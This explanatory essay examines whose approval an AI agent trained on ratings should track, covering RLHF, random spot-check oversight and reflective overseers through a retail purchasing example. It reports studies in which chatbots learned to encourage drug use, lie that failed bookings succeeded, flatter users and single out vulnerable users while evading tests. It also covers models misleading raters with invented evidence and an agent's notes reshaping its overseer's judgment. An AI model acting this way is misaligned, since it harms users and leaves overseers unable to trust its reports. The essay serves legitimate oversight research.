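# Whose Approval Should an AI Agent Track? Actual, Rarely Consulted, Reflective and Hypothetical Overseers

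## What approval-based training is and whose approval it could track

Approval-based training trains an AI agent to take the actions that an overseer would rate highly. The overseer is the person, group or system whose judgment serves as the standard. Approval is the overseer's rating of the action itself, including the effects the overseer expects it to have. A reward for the outcome, by contrast, arrives only after the action has worked or failed.

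The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2014 in an essay, *Approval directed agents*, which the wiki Arbital hosts. Christiano imagines a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give every option "if he considered it at length", then takes the option with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

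This rule contains no goal. Results affect Arthur's choice only because Hugh presumably rates actions higher when he expects them to turn out well.

In chess, for example, an agent that pursues the outcome plays whichever move gives it the best chance of winning, whether or not anyone understands the move. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best after a long look at the board. If the strongest move is a sacrifice that pays off twenty moves later, and Hugh can't see why it works, Arthur won't play it. Christiano concedes that in chess you want moves that are actually good.

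But most work lacks the perfect scoring rule that chess has. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of this family, discusses Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Approval-based training would probably never have found it. When the score is only a rough stand-in for what the designers want, though, a strategy that baffles every expert might be brilliant, or it might exploit the gap between the score and the intention. People can't reliably tell which, so approval-based training gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the exploitative ones.

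Christiano also argues that small design mistakes are easier to correct in an approval-directed agent than in a goal-directed one. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does mediocre work and Hugh soon notices. This argument is persuasive for lazy ratings but much less so for mistaken ones. Christiano admits in the same essay that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find those actions.

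### Ratings, reward models and RLHF

A rating can be a score or a comparison. Christiano has Hugh score actions from 0 to 1, and the scores need to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a crossing in which the bridge collapses, Arthur takes the detour because its expected rating is higher. In practice, developers mostly collect comparisons. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the people who supply the data usually say which of two answers they prefer, and by how much.

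A reward model is a model that learns from such ratings to predict the rating of outputs nobody has rated. The usual version gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

A lead of one point means people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the comparisons people made, much as Elo ratings fit the results of chess games. The output is a single number, which leaves out much about people's preferences. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions.

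Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices, then trains an agent against that model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge the average pair. Because the reward model learned from their choices, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. For language models, Lambert describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers. RLHF is now one of several stages in training these models, and some of the preferences come from other AI systems. Outsiders do not know the exact mix for the latest models.

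RLHF is the closest method in wide use to Christiano's proposal, but they differ in whether later ratings count. The 2017 agent maximized the sum of predicted rewards over time, so an early action earned credit for high ratings that came later. Arthur chooses each action by that action's rating alone. This is myopic optimization, and any foresight has to come from the overseer. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it matters a great deal for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because early steps can change how people rate later ones.

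Most machine learning researchers would say that a system is trying to solve some problem and that ratings are useful data about it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano instead describes the system as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly. Christiano regards this as a choice of language with no technical consequence, but it does change what one worries about. A rater's known mistake is noise to clean up if ratings are evidence about good actions. But a perfectly trained agent reproduces the mistake if the rating is the target, which makes the choice of rater part of the design.

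### The weaker of the two

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano says the less capable of the two therefore sets the limit, so a brilliant Arthur with a mediocre Hugh makes mediocre decisions. Taken at face value, this raises the question of why Hugh doesn't just do the work himself.

The limit is Hugh's ability to judge an action, which usually exceeds his ability to come up with it. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they let the overseer approve plans that the overseer could not have carried out. Judgment also has limits, since the experts who misread Move 37 only had to judge it. Hugh can also judge smaller steps. If he rated a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final move, the whole system could play far better than he does.

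Christiano's other answer is that Hugh needn't rate actions under ordinary conditions. The rule uses the rating he *would* give, so the designers can grant him extra time, assistants, powerful computers, or advice from Arthur itself. He doesn't need to know everything, either. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, describes an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To guide the agent well, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent has. This is much easier than evaluating the whole future, but it is still hard if the agent has read a million documents.

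So the ceiling on the agent depends on which Hugh the designers have in mind, and how much help they give him.

### How good the judge is, and how the judgment arrives

Christiano's essay describes Hugh considering an action "at length", which concerns the quality of his judgment, or how informed, careful and reflective it is. In the same essay, Hugh takes part only in a hypothetical rating process, which concerns delivery, or how his judgment reaches the agent. Discussions of approval often conflate the two by assuming that a judge who is never consulted must also be wise.

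How often a judge is consulted doesn't determine how carefully the judge thinks. Someone who reviews only one decision in a hundred thousand may still be careless, and a thoughtful judge can give real answers if the thinking is short enough to carry out. Christiano suggests that training on real examples might allow week-long interactions between people and AI systems, while a purely hypothetical process could run for much longer.

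The overseer may rate every action, a few, or none, and may do so before or after anyone sees what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options for this timing. At the cautious end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action only if it would help them do so. A little further along, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be right in most cases. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real-world outcome and bases the rating on the final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

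This is in tension with the 2014 essay, where Christiano lists the benefit of hindsight among the resources a hypothetical Hugh might use. Hindsight makes for a better-informed judge, but on Farquhar and colleagues' account it also lets back in the strategies that work for reasons nobody understood.

### One doubtful purchase

An AI purchasing agent for a large retailer might make 10 million decisions a day about what to buy, from whom, and at what price. One might be whether to buy 4,000 space heaters at 30 percent below the usual price from a supplier that registered eight months ago. The expected profit is good, but records the agent can search list the supplier's director as a former director of a firm that the retailer dropped over forced labor.

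An agent that pursues profit buys the heaters. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes this kind of mistake, pointing out that a simple rule for buying assets ignores legal, political and ethical trouble that the rule's author didn't foresee. An approval-trained agent's decision depends on its overseer.

The **actual overseer** is the staff who give the ratings, with the time and knowledge they actually have. Rating all 10 million decisions at four seconds each would take about 11,000 hours a day, or about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action of an agent that executes long chains of them, and it recommends checkpoints and batch review. So the staff rate some purchases and a reward model rates the rest. The staff's screen shows a product, a price and a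 discount. They would approve the heaters based on that information, so the agent buys them.

The **spot-checked overseer** is a senior buyer who reviews a small random sample of cases, with a few hours and the full file for each. The agent predicts this buyer's answer for every decision, including those the buyer never sees. Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001 percent gives a sample of 100 cases a day, which almost certainly doesn't include the heaters. But a buyer who did review that purchase would find the director's history in the file and refuse. If the agent predicts this correctly, it declines the purchase even though no one has reviewed it.

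The **reflective overseer** is an idealized version of the buyer, defined by what the buyer would conclude after long thought with more information and help. This buyer would treat the director's history as only a starting point, and might ask whether the director ran the factory or just sat on the board, and whether shunning everyone connected with the old firm helps its workers or pushes the trade toward less careful customers. The agent has to estimate the buyer's eventual conclusion, which could be a refusal, a purchase on condition of a factory inspection, or something that nobody at the retailer would recognize as company policy.

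To illustrate the **hypothetical overseer**, we can extend the example so that the agent also writes the weekly supplier notes that the buyer reads. After a year of reassuring notes, the buyer thinks that shared directors are routine, and now approves the heaters even with hours to spare and the whole file. The hypothetical overseer is the same buyer in a world where the agent never wrote those notes. That buyer rejects the heaters. Since nobody can consult the hypothetical buyer, the agent or its designers must work out the answer from what they know about the real one.

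### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In this literature, "counterfactual" describes both the spot-checked buyer and the buyer who never read the notes, which causes a lot of confusion.

In Christiano's term *counterfactual oversight*, "counterfactual" refers to what the overseer would say if asked. The overseer is sometimes asked, because some decisions are randomly selected for review. Christiano explains that an agent that can't foresee the selection only has to predict what the human will say given that the human reviews this case. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* identifies the same idea under another name. Christiano also mentions a further step, in which the agent predicts what a person would say if they had been trained to oversee it. That judgment is hypothetical, but the hypothetical still doesn't remove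 the agent's influence.

In the other sense, the word refers to what the overseer would say in a world that the agent had not influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why someone might want an agent to track that answer. Bob at first hates conspiracy content and rates his first exposure to it at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. Over more than two steps, an agent that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will always choose to influence him. Asking Bob at random moments wouldn't reveal the problem, because he has already changed by the time he answers. Random checks would also miss the agent's influence on the retailer's buyer, who has read the notes whether or not the draw picks the heaters.

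Judging by the uninfluenced Bob may not solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose the agent's notes had taught the buyer to check company registers. The agent would have influenced that buyer's judgment too, but the retailer would hardly want the agent to defer to a version of the buyer who had never learned to check them.

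## The case for tracking the ratings people actually give

If the retailer's staff approve the space heaters, the company has a record of who approved them and what was on the screen, and a manager can ask that person why. If the agent expected a refusal, the company learns that the agent's prediction was wrong. These checks are the main attraction of tracking an actual overseer. With a rarely consulted overseer, the company can make them on only a small sample of decisions. It can't make them at all with reflective or hypothetical overseers, since nobody can look up what the buyer would conclude after a year of thought.

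Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the scores with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could predict fairly reliably, before releasing a version, whether users would give it more hearts.

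Han and colleagues also argue for using users' ratings instead of those of paid annotators. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a chatbot trained on their choices learns the researchers' idea of what users want. Users rate responses to their own requests. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues similarly that a video recommender can exploit a reward model's errors, whereas viewers' feedback reflects their real preferences. In live tests, training on viewers' feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent with the reward model. The difference is small, and watch time is a rather limited measure of approval.

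A company that trains its agent on actual ratings also needs no theory of reflection. If it wanted the agent to track the buyer's considered judgment, it would have to decide how long the buyer thinks, what information the buyer has, and which changes of mind count as improvements. With actual ratings, if the staff learn about the supplier's director and start rejecting his products, their new ratings go into the next round of training.

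### Do bad ratings only make a lazy agent?

Real people may rate badly, but Christiano argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully", as Arthur does when Hugh is apathetic. In the essay on Arbital, Christiano extends this to other mistakes. For instance, if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of Arthur's intelligence goes to waste, and Hugh can fix that by trial and error.

This argument claims that bad ratings lead to poor work rather than harmful work, and that somebody notices. Christiano allows one exception to the second claim, for a Hugh who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. This exception seems too narrow, because Hugh can also approve of concealment unintentionally. If Arthur fails to book a flight but reports that he booked it, Hugh may be pleased and give a high rating.

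Han and colleagues did see a fairly graceful failure. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training put on predicted hearts, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also said goodbye too often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations, and a version with a third of the weight on hearts didn't get stuck saying goodbye.

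That is roughly what Christiano predicted. But the reward model also had more serious faults. It was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down correct refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Without other scores to compensate, the results can be much worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please users simulated by other language models. They started mostly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give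 replies like the well-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the badly rated ones.

There were four settings:

- Users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed in a way they couldn't see.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

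Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. None of this looks like apathy. The simulated users rewarded this behavior, so enough training could be expected to produce it. Williams and colleagues were surprised by how little training it took, because the original model almost never behaved this way in most of the settings.

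They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information, and it encouraged only them while giving everyone else proper advice. In the main version, the background implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

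This weakens the claim that somebody notices. A reviewer who picked conversations at random would have to read 50 on average to find one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, because the chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety data into every training round, up to 75 percent of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which would have given a developer more reason to trust it. The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started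 talking people out of their trips, which is harder to catch than a false claim. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting about harmful choices was unrealistic. No large company is known to train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. So in 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that the result would carry over to a real product, where these ratings would be one signal among many.

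### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI supplied a partial test the following spring. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

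OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favor agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations increased it in some cases. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated these causes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

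Before launch, the new version did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone than sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

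By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, and the restoration took about a day.

Defenders of actual ratings can fairly point out that the bad GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, and that user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to act. It is hard to imagine catching a mistaken theory of reflection so quickly. But the first round of user ratings had favored the launch. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The failure was also easy to notice because the flattery was widespread. If the update had flattered only a few vulnerable users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues,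 there would have been far fewer signs of a problem.

Real users may reward the same kind of behavior that those simulated users did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of the first problem, false beliefs. They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got thumbs up more often than average.

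This held across conversation topics, so it isn't explained just by people who discuss relationships giving higher ratings than people who discuss code. But the comparison is between different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the preference that Williams and colleagues had to assume in 2024 does seem to exist among real users.

### Would better raters help?

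One reply is to stop relying on users and pay trained people to do the rating. Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the underlying model, with trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. Users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team used only two of them, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up, and only to help select training examples. The team also filtered out comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to judge replies by either.

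Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement. Since engagement was the goal, this is evidence that trained annotators give a steadier signal, but little evidence about whether those annotators protect users' interests.

A better reason to prefer annotators, which Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It therefore can't adapt its tricks to one person's weaknesses and has to use ones that work on annotators in general. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, meaning a reward model trained on comparisons, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to invite the behavior that worried them and had the preference model choose from up to 32 replies to each. Its choices contained about as much of that behavior as replies picked without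 it. This is a better result than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a preference model that neither rewards nor penalizes the behavior won't train it away.

Careful, paid raters can still be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and students to judge computer programs. The raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for being right. Each rater judged work from a model before and after RLHF. Training hardly improved the work, but raters approved of it more often. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained model made up convincing evidence,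 and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater had time to try.

The common claim that this proves ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead now needs a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the training setup cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Because the reward model also never saw the passages, a model trained this way could only learn to sound right, not to answer correctly.

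Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering setups. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the original effect depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, for which about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were cut short.

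*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long article. The second point is somewhat convincing, since the retailer's staff, for example, never see the file on the director. But if so, the experiment tests ratings given without the evidence, and the remedy is to show raters the evidence. The results are still troubling, because Wen and colleagues' human raters did have the passages, and in three minutes they accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained model.

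Defenders also suggest giving raters AI assistants that criticize an answer, write tests for a program, or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Williams and colleagues used AI judges of this sort as filters in their experiment, and the judges were good at spotting open encouragement of drug use but often missed a gentle nudge away from a booking.

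### Raters who get worse with practice

All of this assumes that a rater's ability stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents wears it down. An agent on a long task keeps asking for permission, and people who get dozens of requests stop reading them. They see more plans, tool calls and reports than they can follow, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

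The longer-term problem is that people lose skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. At the retailer, someone who has approved an agent's purchases for two years may no longer remember how to investigate a supplier.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers may train the next agent on approvals that tired people gave to the last one. This would undermine the graceful-failure argument, which relies on Hugh noticing that the work has become worse, because his judgment would have declined too.

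*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on decades of research on automation and newer studies of people using chatbots and coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure how fast raters decline or how much worse the next agent becomes. Their remedies are mostly familiar from other safety-critical work. Developers could build in pauses that make people think before approving, and employers could rotate staff, teach them to recognize fatigue, and have them keep doing some of the work themselves. These measures all slow oversight, which works against the agent's purpose of saving time.

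### Asking again after the purchase

Another reply is to ask the same people for their ratings later. Someone who has just been told that a television has 8K resolution will be happy with the advice, but they will rate it lower after the television arrives without 8K.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so a second language model simulates the consequences. For example, a shopper talks to a chatbot and decides whether to buy a product. The second model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The rater sees this outcome before giving a rating.

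The reason it should work is easiest to see in a simplified version of their mathematics. Let $s$ be the facts, such as the television's true resolution, and let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is how well the shopper does, given the facts and what someone in that state of mind decides to buy. A rating on the spot and a rating in hindsight are then estimates of two different averages:

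$$V_{\text{on the spot}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s, z)]$$

The first average takes the facts from $b$, the shopper's beliefs, which the chatbot has just been shaping. The second takes them from $P$, the simulator's estimate, which depends on information $w$ that excludes the conversation. A lie about the resolution raises the first average but can't raise the second, because nothing the chatbot says changes the simulator's television, and the lie only leads to a worse purchase. This works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, provided that the chatbot can't influence its errors.

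Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to serve shoppers played by language models. When the shoppers rated the service on the spot, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their real benefit fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase. The benefit score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

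| | Chatbot trained on ratings given on the spot | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the two chatbots on the spot scored them almost the same, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. More careful raters wouldn't necessarily have done better, because the information they needed was hidden until after the decision. This is probably the best evidence that actual overseers can give good ratings if someone asks them at the right time.

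It is also a favorable case, because the shoppers had one clear requirement and the answer arrived within minutes. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations. Another problem is that rating by outcomes can reward multi-step strategies that succeed for reasons nobody understands.

Hindsight also helps only if people find out that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found signs in some conversations that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its claims. Users who sent messages Claude had written and then felt the words weren't their own gave low ratings. This is partly a selection effect, because the classifier often identified these users by their expressions of regret. Users who had taken on false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, and most of them still held those beliefs. Asking them again later wouldn't help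 unless something had changed their minds.

The retailer could have the same trouble with the heaters. If they arrive on time and sell out by January, the staff will rate the purchase highly in hindsight too, unless somebody tells them about the director.

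## The case for tracking an overseer who is rarely consulted

A senior buyer with the full file would refuse the heaters, but no retailer can spend four hours reviewing each of its 10 million daily purchases. If the agent can predict the buyer's answers, the buyer only has to review enough cases to keep the predictions accurate.

### The coin flip

Christiano's procedure for this, in *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, works roughly as follows:

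1. The agent predicts how the buyer would rate its options if this case went to review.
2. It acts on that prediction straight away.
3. A biased coin determines whether the case goes to review. In Christiano's example it comes up heads 0.001 percent of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
4. On heads, the buyer gets the file, takes hours or days over it, and enters a rating that the agent learns from. On tails, nobody looks at the case.

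The agent does the same thing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the review isn't a veto. If the heater purchase is selected for review, the heaters may already be in the warehouse when the buyer rejects them, and the rejection only improves later purchases.

That essay puts the coin flip before the agent's decision, but Christiano puts it afterwards in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital. The order doesn't matter if the agent can't see or predict the result. Flipping the coin afterwards is safer, though, because when the agent decides, there is no result yet for it to discover.

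The overseer can be slow because nobody is waiting for the answer. Christiano suggests it could be a group of people, or even a whole democracy, though he admits this would raise a few practical issues. The retailer might add a lawyer and someone who knows the factories. The retailer also doesn't have to list every reason for refusing a purchase in advance. If a new sanctions law makes a supplier unacceptable, a good predictor can predict that the buyer would now refuse, even if the buyer hasn't yet rated a case under that law.

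### Why the checked cases match the rest

The main attraction of the coin is a guarantee about the cases nobody checks. Let $x$ stand for a case together with what the agent did about it. If the coin is independent of $x$, then

$$P(x \mid \text{checked}) = P(x \mid \text{unchecked})$$

When the purchases to be checked are drawn at random, every kind of purchase and every kind of mistake is as common among them as among the rest, apart from chance. If the buyer would reject 10 percent of all the agent's purchases, the buyer will reject about 10 percent of the checked ones. The draw has to be unpredictable so that the agent can't tell which purchases will be checked and be careful only with those.

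The usual way to train a system offers no such guarantee. Suppose the buyers rated 10,000 purchases in April, and the retailer trained the agent on those ratings and then stopped collecting more. By November the agent would be dealing with new suppliers, products and laws, so the April ratings would be less relevant. Some suppliers might also have worked out what the agent tends to buy. Christiano is most concerned about this last kind of change, where deploying a learning system alters the cases it has to deal with.

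The April ratings could also contain a misleading pattern. If every crooked supplier in the April files happened to be less than a year old, the agent might learn to distrust young companies and ignore directors. That rule would score well on the April data, then fail as soon as a crooked supplier bought an old company. If reviews were drawn at random from live purchases, they would include the old company's sales in proportion to their number, and the buyer's rejections would count against the rule.

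A fixed training set also makes it unclear what the agent should predict. In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano explains that such an agent in effect does what the overseer would have approved "if this situation had appeared in training". But a file that mentions an October factory fire could hardly have appeared in April, so the agent may have to predict what the buyer would have made of a fire that hadn't happened yet. With the coin, the agent predicts the outcome of a review that has a small but real chance of taking place.

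The guarantee is only that the reviews give a fair picture of how the agent behaves, even if it behaves badly. An agent that keeps learning can still make mistakes before it has adjusted to a change. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly during that period, possibly in a malign way.

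Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure coin. The procedure is useful because it adds relatively little overhead and still works in extreme cases. It made him much more optimistic about controlling AI through supervised learning, which trains a system on labeled examples. He had expected that human ratings could only help an AI pursue goals defined in some other way, and would never be good enough to define correct behavior themselves.

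### What 100 reviews a day can measure

At four hours each, the 100 daily reviews take 400 hours of work, or 50 people working eight-hour days.

| | Time per review | Reviews a day | Hours a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rate every purchase | 4 seconds | 10 million | 11,000 | 1,400 |
| Senior buyers review every purchase | 4 hours | 10 million | 40 million | 5 million |
| Senior buyers review a random sample | 4 hours | 100 | 400 | 50 |

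Each case in the sample gets 3,600 times as much attention as the staff could give it, with less than 4 percent of the labor. Fifty senior buyers is still a large department, but a retailer of this size could plausibly afford it.

The reviews also let the retailer estimate how the buyers would rate the agent's decisions overall. A standard method is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection:

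$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $S$ is the set of reviewed ones, $r_i$ is the rating of decision $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that it goes to review. Decision $i$ adds $r_i / p_i$ to the sum with probability $p_i$ and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds $r_i$. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many draws it averages to the true mean rating.

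With a rate of 0.001 percent, each reviewed purchase stands for 100,000. Suppose the buyers give 1 to a purchase they approve and 0 to one they reject, and that they would approve 90 percent of all purchases. For exactly 100 reviews, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

So on about 19 days out of 20, the estimate will fall between 84 and 96 percent. That range is too wide to detect a small decline from one day to the next. After 30 days and 3,000 reviews, the margin shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1.

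However, a separate coin flip for every purchase doesn't produce exactly 100 reviews a day. Some days will have 90 and others 110. If the buyers approve 99 out of 110, the formula gives 99 percent, although the buyers approved only 90 percent of the purchases they reviewed. This extra noise roughly triples the standard error, to about 9.5 points. The retailer can remove most of it by dividing by the actual number of reviews, or by drawing exactly 100 purchases each day.

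The error depends on how many cases the buyers review and hardly at all on how many decisions the agent makes. A retailer with a billion daily purchases would learn about as much from 100 reviews as a smaller one would, so the rate of consultation can be very low. But this is only true of the average, and the retailer would learn very little from 100 reviews about a mistake that happens once in a million purchases, however terrible it is.

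Weighting also lets the retailer review a larger share of the purchases where more money is at stake. It could review 5 percent of the 1,000 largest purchases, which gives 50 reviews with a weight of 20 each, and spend the other 50 reviews on everything else, with a weight of about 200,000 each. The estimate remains unbiased. The agent may learn that large purchases are more likely to be reviewed, but it still can't tell which ones will be.

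The retailer could skip the predictor and use the weighted ratings directly as rewards. The agent would receive 100,000 times the rating for a reviewed purchase and nothing for the rest, and the average reward would be correct. But the reward for a single approved purchase would have a standard deviation of about 316, compared with a true rating of 1, so the agent would learn very slowly. A predictor makes better use of each review because it can apply what it learns to similar cases.

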